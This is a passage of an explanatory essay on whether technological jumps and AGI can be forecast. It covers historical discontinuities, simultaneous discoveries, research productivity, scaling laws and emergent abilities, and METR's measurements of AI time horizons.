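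But aeroplanes had been improving steadily. The Wrights' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the best liners a few years later. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. It could fly only a few hundred feet, so aeroplanes could not affect the record until their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed. By then they were far faster than ships. Someone tracking their range could have seen the jump coming, and the Daily Mail had offered a prize for the flight before the First World War.

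For missiles, Grace states outright that a forecaster could plausibly have predicted the jump. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so its speed determines how far it goes. If a missile leaves the ground at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees, and one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, it lands at a distance of

*R* = *v*²/*g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is *v*/√2, which equals √(*gR*/2). For an ocean 2,600 kilometres wide, this comes to about 3,570 metres a second, or 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the group's records before then, a Lockheed Constellation of 1945, managed 288. A missile that could cross the Atlantic at all therefore had to beat the record about 24 times over. Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of some 320 kilometres in 1944, and three doublings of that would be nearly enough. A forecaster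 who expected the range to keep growing could have worked out both the size of the jump and roughly when it would come.

Nuclear weapons followed no such trend. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from half that of TNT to twice that. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had known since the early twentieth century that atoms held far more energy than chemical bonds, so they could have estimated how large a jump was possible. But before fission was discovered in 1938, they could not have projected when the jump would come, because no measurable trend led up to it. Grace says that people understood the weapons were possible only when it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale. The first test came six and a half years after the discovery.

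The new superconductor came with even less warning. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance, at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at roughly that limit, and a year later a related material did so above 90 degrees. Progress sped up from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. Such changes of pace were common after jumps. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as one of those changes, so a forecaster who has just seen a jump has reason to be wary of relying on the old trend.

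AGI could resemble the aeroplane if AI systems already have most of the necessary abilities but are held back by one that is improving, such as reliability over long tasks. Its arrival could then look sudden to the public but be predictable to anyone tracking that ability. If AGI instead depends on an unknown learning method, it could resemble the atomic bomb, and there may be nothing to track until somebody finds that method.

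### How common are jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one robust jump of a century or more, and such jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of each trend's total progress. The group warns that these figures are at best an upper limit for other technologies. It had collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, then looked for data on some of them, a method that would overstate how common jumps are.

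In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid a sample selected for sudden jumps in progress. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test that AI Impacts used, which gives 4 out of 50, or roughly 10 per cent. For technologies that did jump, he put the chance of a jump at about 1 per cent a year.

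Sempere relied on his own judgement after reading encyclopedia entries and had no measured trend for most of the technologies. He acknowledged that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many. Of the eight technologies that both projects covered, Sempere thought seven were plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. His list also has a selection problem, because a technology has to succeed before it gets into a history of technology.

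Measuring jumps in years can also hide transformative advances in fields that progress quickly. Explosives improved fourfold in a thousand years, so a new explosive 15 per cent stronger than the last would have been a century ahead of trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute in AI grows tenfold each year, so an advance would have to be worth a factor of ten billion to count as a ten-year jump. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years in chess programs or in image recognition, where AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

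One critic of Sempere's count asked to whom a jump is supposed to seem sudden. A few specialists may watch a measurement rise for years without knowing what it will lead to, while governments and companies notice nothing until the effects reach them. A smooth curve drawn afterwards would not have helped them prepare.

### Discoveries that several people make at once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that what people can invent depends on what their culture already knows. The steamboat,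 for example, had to wait for the steam engine, but many people could think of putting the engine in a boat once it existed.

Simultaneous discovery is relevant to predicting the content of discoveries as well as their timing. If two people independently reach the same idea in the same decade, existing knowledge must have narrowed the possibilities a good deal. The individual inventor then matters less, and so does our inability to predict what that person will think.

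In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discoveries were the normal case. He and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied 264 of them. He argued that discoveries with a single author often look unique only because other scientists abandoned the same work when they saw it in print. As evidence, he cited scientists who learned that somebody had beaten them to a discovery. He and Barber found that the physicist Lord Kelvin acknowledged at least 32 such cases in about 400 papers and addresses.

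Chance could produce much the same pattern, however. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The chance that everyone misses a given apple is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37 per cent. This is the same mathematics as the model of randomly arriving breakthroughs, with an average of one hand per apple. Merton's cases fit it fairly well:

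| Number of discoverers | Price's apples | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed this into an argument against inevitability. He fitted the same kind of distribution to several lists of multiple discoveries and found that the average number of discoverers per possible discovery was around one. If discoveries were inevitable, the average should be much higher. An average of five, for example, would mean that fewer than 1 per cent of possible discoveries were missed and that most had four or more discoverers. If the average is only one, two people will still quite often make the same discovery by chance, but more than a third of possible discoveries will be missed.

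Nobody can observe the discoveries that people missed, so Simonton had to infer their number from the shape of the rest of the distribution. The last row of the table also suggests that some discoveries are more ready to be made at a given time than others, since 17 of Merton's cases had five or more discoverers and about four such cases would be expected by chance. Still, Simonton's reply weakens the inference that a discovery several people made was bound to be made at that time.

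For AGI, the number of people searching may matter more than the dispute over inevitability. In the apple model, tripling the number of pickers would cut the share of missed apples from 37 to 5 per cent. AI research has grown enormously, so an idea within reach today should be less likely to go unnoticed than one within reach in 1980, although the model assumes that every apple is equally easy to reach. The model also doesn't predict when an idea will be found. Bell and Gray filed their telephone claims hours apart, whereas Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity in 1865 and other botanists rediscovered them only in 1900.

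### More researchers for the same progress

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested that assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth of a technology or an economy by the effort that went into it:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling roughly as Moore's law predicted, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while research productivity fell to one forty-first of its earlier level. Growth is the product of the two, so it fell to 23/41 of its earlier rate, or a little over half.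 The paper also found falling research productivity in crop yields and medicine.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research productivity across the whole economy halves about every 13 years, so steady growth requires the number of researchers to double in that time. This is evidence only about the rate of progress, because the figures don't measure what the researchers found.

The chip figures show how much a smooth trend can depend on growing research effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times from 1971 to 2014. If the difficulty of doubling them rose 18-fold over that period in equal steps, each doubling made the next one about 14 per cent harder. Had the industry kept its 1971 workforce throughout, the first doubling would have taken two years, the second 2.3, the third 2.6 and so on. By 2014 the count would have doubled only about ten and a half times, so chips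 would have held about 1,500 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of roughly three million times as many. The next doubling would have taken eight years.

Critics can object to treating constant percentage growth as constant progress. Each doubling adds more transistors than all earlier doublings combined, so in absolute terms the researchers of 2014 achieved far more than those of 1971. The choice of measure affects whether one says that ideas are getting harder to find, but a forecaster who extrapolates the percentage has the same problem either way, because that percentage held up only while the industry kept hiring.

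The AI research workforce has also been growing, by about 11 per cent a year on Davidson's estimate. A trend in AI performance could therefore slow if investors lost interest, even without a scientific obstacle, or speed up if AI systems took over much of the research.

### The regular pace of novelty

In *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2014), Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto and colleagues counted how often something new appeared in long sequences of events: words in books, songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on a bookmarking site. "New" could mean new to one person, such as a song they had not played before. In every case, novelties became rarer as the sequence went on, but the total kept growing along a predictable curve.

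They explained this with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, and returns it with *ρ* more balls of the same colour, so familiar things become more popular. If the colour has never come up before, the person also adds *ν* + 1 balls in colours that were not in the urn. Each novelty thus makes further novelties possible, as the invention of the web page made the search engine possible. When *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, the number of different colours seen after *n* draws grows in proportion to

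*n*^(*ν*/*ρ*)

If *ν* is half of *ρ*, it takes four times as many draws to see twice as many colours.

Someone watching the urn can predict how many new colours will come up, but not which new colour will be next. Some of the colours that will eventually come up are not yet in the urn. But every novelty counts equally in that number, so a forecaster could predict exactly how many new machine-learning methods researchers will publish next year without knowing whether one of them would lead to AGI.

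It is hard to predict when an individual scientist will produce their most important work. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues studied the careers of 2,887 physicists. They ranked each physicist's papers by citations received within ten years and found that the most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Scientists tend to produce their best-known work fairly early because they publish more then, and each paper has the same chance of becoming their most cited. A physicist who has written 20 of an eventual 50 papers therefore has a 60 per cent chance of not yet having written the most cited one.

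Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's impact as the product of luck and a personal factor that stayed stable throughout a career. From a scientist's early papers they could forecast later citations fairly well, but not when the most cited paper would appear. If such high points are independent across scientists, a forecaster could predict their overall rate without predicting any one of them, as an insurer does with claims. Within one career, however, they are not entirely independent. Lu Liu, Dashun Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 that a scientist's most cited papers tend to come close together, in "hot streaks" that begin at random times. If whole fields also have streaks, breakthroughs would cluster, and their timing would be more uncertain than a model with independent arrivals implies.

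### Predicting the results of experiments

Recent tests come closer to predicting content. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo, Akilles Rechardt and colleagues took summaries of published studies and made a second version of each with the result changed. For example, a brain region might become more active in one version and less active in the other. Language models and 171 neuroscientists then tried to pick the real one. The neuroscientists averaged 63 per cent and the models 81 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were also more often right when they were more confident. The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the studies and found no sign that they had.

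Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues found something similar in social science the same year. They asked GPT-4 to predict how people would respond in 70 survey experiments. Across the 476 effects those experiments had measured, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85. It was just as high for studies that had not been published when the model's training data ended.

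These are predictions of results that nobody in the test had seen, so the details of new knowledge are sometimes predictable. But the researchers had already done much of the work by choosing a question and designing an experiment to answer it. The neuroscience test only required choosing between the correct answer and a wrong one. This is like showing MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker drawings of a round wheel and a square one and asking which would roll. AGI may require a question that nobody has asked, and neither test measures whether a model can find one.

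Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues applied the method to AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They asked human experts and a language model which of two competing ideas from research papers would score better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, the experts chose correctly 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier results and able to look up related papers reached 64 per cent. It scored 77 per cent on the full set of published ideas, but about 64 per cent on new, unpublished ideas.

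The experts' score is a reason to be cautious about anyone, including the head of a laboratory, who claims to know which line of research will lead to AGI. The model's score is more relevant to the speed of progress, because a laboratory that could test only one idea in each pair would, with the model's help, choose the better one about 64 times in 100 instead of 50, and so would run fewer experiments on the worse ideas.

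## What training experiments can predict

AI experts may be poor at guessing which of two new ideas will work better, but developers are much better at predicting the results of training the same kind of model with more compute.

### How a scaling-law experiment works

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute. The error is usually the pretraining loss, which researchers measure on text that the model did not see in training. For each token (a word or part of a word), they take the probability *q* that the model gave to the correct token, and they average −ln *q* over the whole text. A loss of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e², or 7.4, equally likely tokens.

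The experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers choose a network design, a training procedure and a source of text, and keep them the same throughout.
2. They train a series of small models, each with more compute than the last.
3. They measure the loss of each model and fit a curve to the results.
4. They use the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model.
5. They train the larger model and compare its loss with the prediction.

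The curve usually has the form

*L*(*C*) = *c* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and the fit determines *a*, *b* and *c*. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect model could not always guess the next word, because people can finish most sentences in several ways. The rest is a power law, so if researchers subtract *c* and plot the remainder on logarithmic scales, they get a straight line. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to how far these lines extend, since researchers can use cheap models to predict the loss of very expensive ones.

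In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law with model size, data and compute, and some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The shape of the network made little difference. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute reduced the loss by only about 11 per cent.

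### A worked example

Kaplan and colleagues also used their curves to advise developers on how to allocate more compute. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much training text. Developers then built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens of text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

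*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data.

DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

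Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained a new model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). The formula gives a loss of 1.937 for a model of this size trained on this much text. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on all 19 collections they compared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.

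Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered about 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points on a published chart and repeated the fit. DeepMind's researchers later confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. Margins of error as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula supports the main advice, since it favours about 20 tokens per parameter, as in Chinchilla.

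However, the corrected formula has an irreducible loss of 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference hardly matters for Gopher, whose predicted loss is about 2.0 under both formulas. For a model with 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, split evenly between size and data, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.78 and the corrected one 1.86. Under the corrected formula, no model of this kind could reach 1.78, however large. Two formulas can therefore predict nearly the same loss for a model that researchers have already trained but imply different limits for much larger models.

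### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer-range prediction. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, researchers very accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. They used no partial results from GPT-4's run, and they measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data.

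OpenAI's researchers also registered predictions, before GPT-4's training ended, for part of its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They extrapolated from models trained with at most one thousandth of the compute, assuming that the average logarithm of the pass rate would follow a power law. They sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the result for the third easiest, where the prediction was again very accurate. They reported that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

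OpenAI used smaller models' results to predict GPT-4's pass rate on coding problems, but left out the 15 hardest. The method works only if the small models solve a problem at least occasionally, because otherwise nobody can estimate their pass rate. This seriously limits its use for predicting AGI, since the abilities people most want to forecast may be ones that no small model shows at all. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

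### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities a year before GPT-4's release. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 8 per cent with 13 billion parameters and 80 per cent with 175 billion. The paper compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than on average for a season. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and three-digit sums make up very little of that text, so a model can learn to add without much change in its overall loss.

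*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) lists dozens of abilities that larger models have and smaller ones do not. The paper calls these abilities emergent. The smaller models lack them, so nobody could predict them just by extrapolating those models' scores.

One of their examples also shows that researchers can mistake a lack of compute for a missing idea. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and they suggested trying a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance. A forecaster who relied on the developers' explanation would have counted a breakthrough that wasn't needed for this task.

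### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. They replotted the results using scores that gave partial credit and found mostly smooth improvement, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

Suppose that a task has *n* steps and that one mistake makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*^*n*. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the rate of mistakes:

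| Relative compute | Accuracy per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 100 | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 98.75% | 78% | 28% |

A forecaster who saw only the first two models' 20-step scores would probably conclude that the models could not do the task and were hardly improving. A forecaster who had measured accuracy per step could see that the error rate had halved, and could predict that the fourth model would score 36 per cent. Scores on the 100-step task show the same kind of rise, but the rise takes about a hundred times more compute.

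A sudden rise in the final score can still matter. A company that wants a working program gains little from one with 19 of 20 steps correct, so the model may suddenly become useful to it. Researchers can predict this more easily by measuring the steps, if they know what the steps are, but nobody has a complete list for a job such as running a research project. Real mistakes also aren't independent, and a model that notices and corrects its own errors will do better than the figures in the table.

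Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring method made improvement look sudden. On six tasks that seemed to show sudden improvement, they found that the loss on the correct answers was falling while the scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring method was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer from a list.

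Later experiments support them to some extent. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on certain tasks models improved only once their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when the score gave partial credit. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on small models trained on addition and then tested on sums of a different length. Researchers trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models fell into separate better and worse clusters, even on a continuous score. In such cases a forecaster who knew the model's size, data and compute exactly could still give only the probability that it would learn the skill.

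### How often task scores follow a law

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39 per cent), scores improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, moved erratically, rose and then fell, got steadily worse or showed no trend.

The results also depended on seemingly minor details. On one test of common-sense questions, scores showed no consistent trend in one research project but improved smoothly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. Changing the text on which researchers measured the loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. The figure of 39 per cent describes one set of models and tasks, so it isn't an estimate for AI abilities in general. Lourie and colleagues thought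 that better methods might make task scores more predictable.

Apple researchers reported better results five months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They predicted scores directly from compute, without first predicting the loss, using the formula

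−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*

where *Q* is the share of correct answers, after a correction for guessing, and the fit determines *A* and *α* for each test. Suppose that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side. Each tenfold increase then replaces *Q* with its square root, so a score of 1 per cent becomes 10, then 32, then 56 and then 75 per cent. The formula can therefore describe a slow start followed by a rapid rise.

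Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of larger ones on 12 popular tests. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest average error on any test was 5.6 points, for school mathematics problems.

This is strong evidence that developers can sometimes predict scores, not just loss, but Krajewski and colleagues made the task easier in two ways. The larger models used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest models used to fit the formula, whereas GPT-4 used at least 1,000 times as much as the models used to predict its programming score. They also left out models that scored within 5 percentage points of chance, because those results were too noisy. The formula works once a model has begun to succeed, so these tests provide little evidence about whether developers can predict when an ability will first appear.

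Researchers can get earlier evidence by letting a model try each problem many times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that the number of attempts changes how steeply results improve with compute, so researchers can also adjust that number to make scores more predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

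Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied why researchers often fail to find scaling laws in small models. Small models are very sensitive to the settings developers choose before training, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no usable law. With 256 combinations they found an accurate one, even though they fitted it to models with as few as 4 million parameters.

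The study's scaling law predicted the loss of models about ten times larger than those used to fit it. For still larger models it became unreliable, because resampling the same experiments gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. The study also relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as the training data stays the same. Developers change their data all the time, and when they do, a lower loss may no longer mean a more capable model.

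### Gains from reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for pretraining cover only part of how developers now build models. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that led to good results more likely. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning from people's ratings of GPT-4's answers hardly changed the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions. Forecasting its scores on those exams therefore mostly required predicting the results of pretraining.

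That is less true of the models since 2024 that reason step by step, because developers train them heavily on problems with checkable answers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can raise task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. A forecast based only on pretraining compute will miss those gains.

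There is much less evidence on how predictable reinforcement-learning runs are. Ganguli and colleagues cite older research on Atari video games in which repeated runs gave very different results when only the random starting values changed. But Devvrit Khatri and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning on language models followed S-shaped curves when the training procedure was stable. They could predict how a run would continue, up to 100,000 hours of chip time, from its early part.

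An S-shaped curve levels off at a ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues found that different training procedures had different ceilings. They forecast how a chosen procedure would perform on problems whose answers a computer can check. Their forecasts don't cover better procedures, which could raise the ceiling, or the many valuable kinds of work, such as managing people, that have no such answers.

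### When the method changes

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually measure scaling laws while keeping everything else the same, including the network design and training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a description of a particular range of experiments, not a universal theorem.

This limits how far ahead researchers can use the laws. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues reported, compute increases about 3.75-fold a year, because the world spends more on AI hardware and each dollar buys more compute. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase like the one in the GPT-4 prediction takes about seven years, so in principle researchers could use today's small models to predict the loss of models that companies will be able to afford in the 2030s.

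But companies will probably not train those models with today's methods. Genewein and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress is threefold per year. At that rate, better methods would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2,000 over seven years. Even a scaling law that is accurate for today's methods could therefore badly underestimate the best models of the 2030s. How fast loss falls each year depends on these improvements as well as on larger budgets, so researchers have to measure that rate separately.

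Chinchilla was one such improvement. By Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula, a model with 46 billion parameters and 920 billion training tokens would match Gopher's loss with about half the compute. Kaplan and colleagues had measured how loss fell with compute over a huge range, but their curves did not predict that another team would find this saving two years later. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly training adjusts the parameters, for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that matching the schedule to the amount of text gave better results, and that the mismatch had made training on less text look worse than it was.

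Small experiments can help researchers choose between proposed methods faster. Researchers took nearly three years to settle where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer in 2026 by training hundreds of small models, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. They could do this because both designs already existed. If AGI needs a design that nobody has proposed, researchers cannot test it in small models, and forecasters cannot use these experiments to predict how long it will take someone to think of it.

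## Measured trends in AI capability

Each year's best models combine new designs, better data, more compute and other improvements. A forecaster can test these models as companies release them and extrapolate the results. The trend includes the effect of inventions, as the price records of solar panels and transistors did. Experiments that keep the method fixed leave out that effect, so they cannot predict how fast such models will improve.

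### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. That is awkward to extrapolate, because a score cannot rise above 100 and has no obvious relation to useful work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

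1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest took people a second or so, and the longest took up to 30 hours.
2. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the time themselves.
3. They ran each AI model about eight times on every task.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the human time.
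5. They plotted the models' time horizons against their release dates.

The curve in the fourth step is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time people need and *h* is the time horizon. The fit determines *h* and *β*, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could complete 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than *h*. If the factor is five, *β* is about 0.86. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, so it should have completed 80 per cent of 22-minute tasks but only about one in eight 18-hour tasks.

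A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 per cent range of 166 to 240 days).

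### What the seven-month trend implied for late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The table shows what a forecaster could have calculated for 20 November 2026 from either of two models released in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues found the second rate, 143 days, using only models from 2024.

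| Starting point | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 143 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes in February 2025 | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| o3, 110 minutes in April 2025 | 13 hours | 31 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours, from two to more than three times what the seven-month doubling trend predicted. Models reached that horizon seven to twelve months earlier than the trend implied. Even the fastest doubling time in the published range, 166 days, gives no more than 21 hours. That range covered the uncertainty from testing a limited set of tasks, but Kwa and colleagues warned that it did not allow for the trend itself changing.

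The faster trend predicted later results much better than the long-run trend, so a forecaster who followed the usual advice to trust the longer record would have done worse. Kwa and colleagues had noticed that models since 2024 lay above the long-run line, but they had little confidence in the recent rate because it was based on seven models.

Extrapolating from the latest measurement, as the random-walk model of technology prices does, would have reduced the error. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that growth at the old rate from there would give somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

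Some of the apparent speed-up may come from changes to the test tasks. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 consequently fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were largely the same.

### How much the measurement can be trusted

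Most errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If people needed twice as long for every task, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that factor equals only about four months of progress. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for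 this without data that METR has not released.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4's release in 2023 and early 2025, which could explain some of the fast growth in those years.

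On METR's revised tests, the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 3.7 months. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with task length in this range, so an uneven relationship between the two cannot explain the growth.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that AI has no scale on which each step represents the same increase in ability, as each degree does for temperature. If so, forecasters can still predict when models will reach a 100-hour horizon, but they cannot infer from the curve's shape whether intelligence itself is growing exponentially or slowing down.

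### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes closer to a fixed scale, since developers can measure every model on the same text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use loss to compare their models. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own code, as it did for the GPT-4 prediction.

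GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among e^0.99, or about 2.7, equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing among about 2.1.

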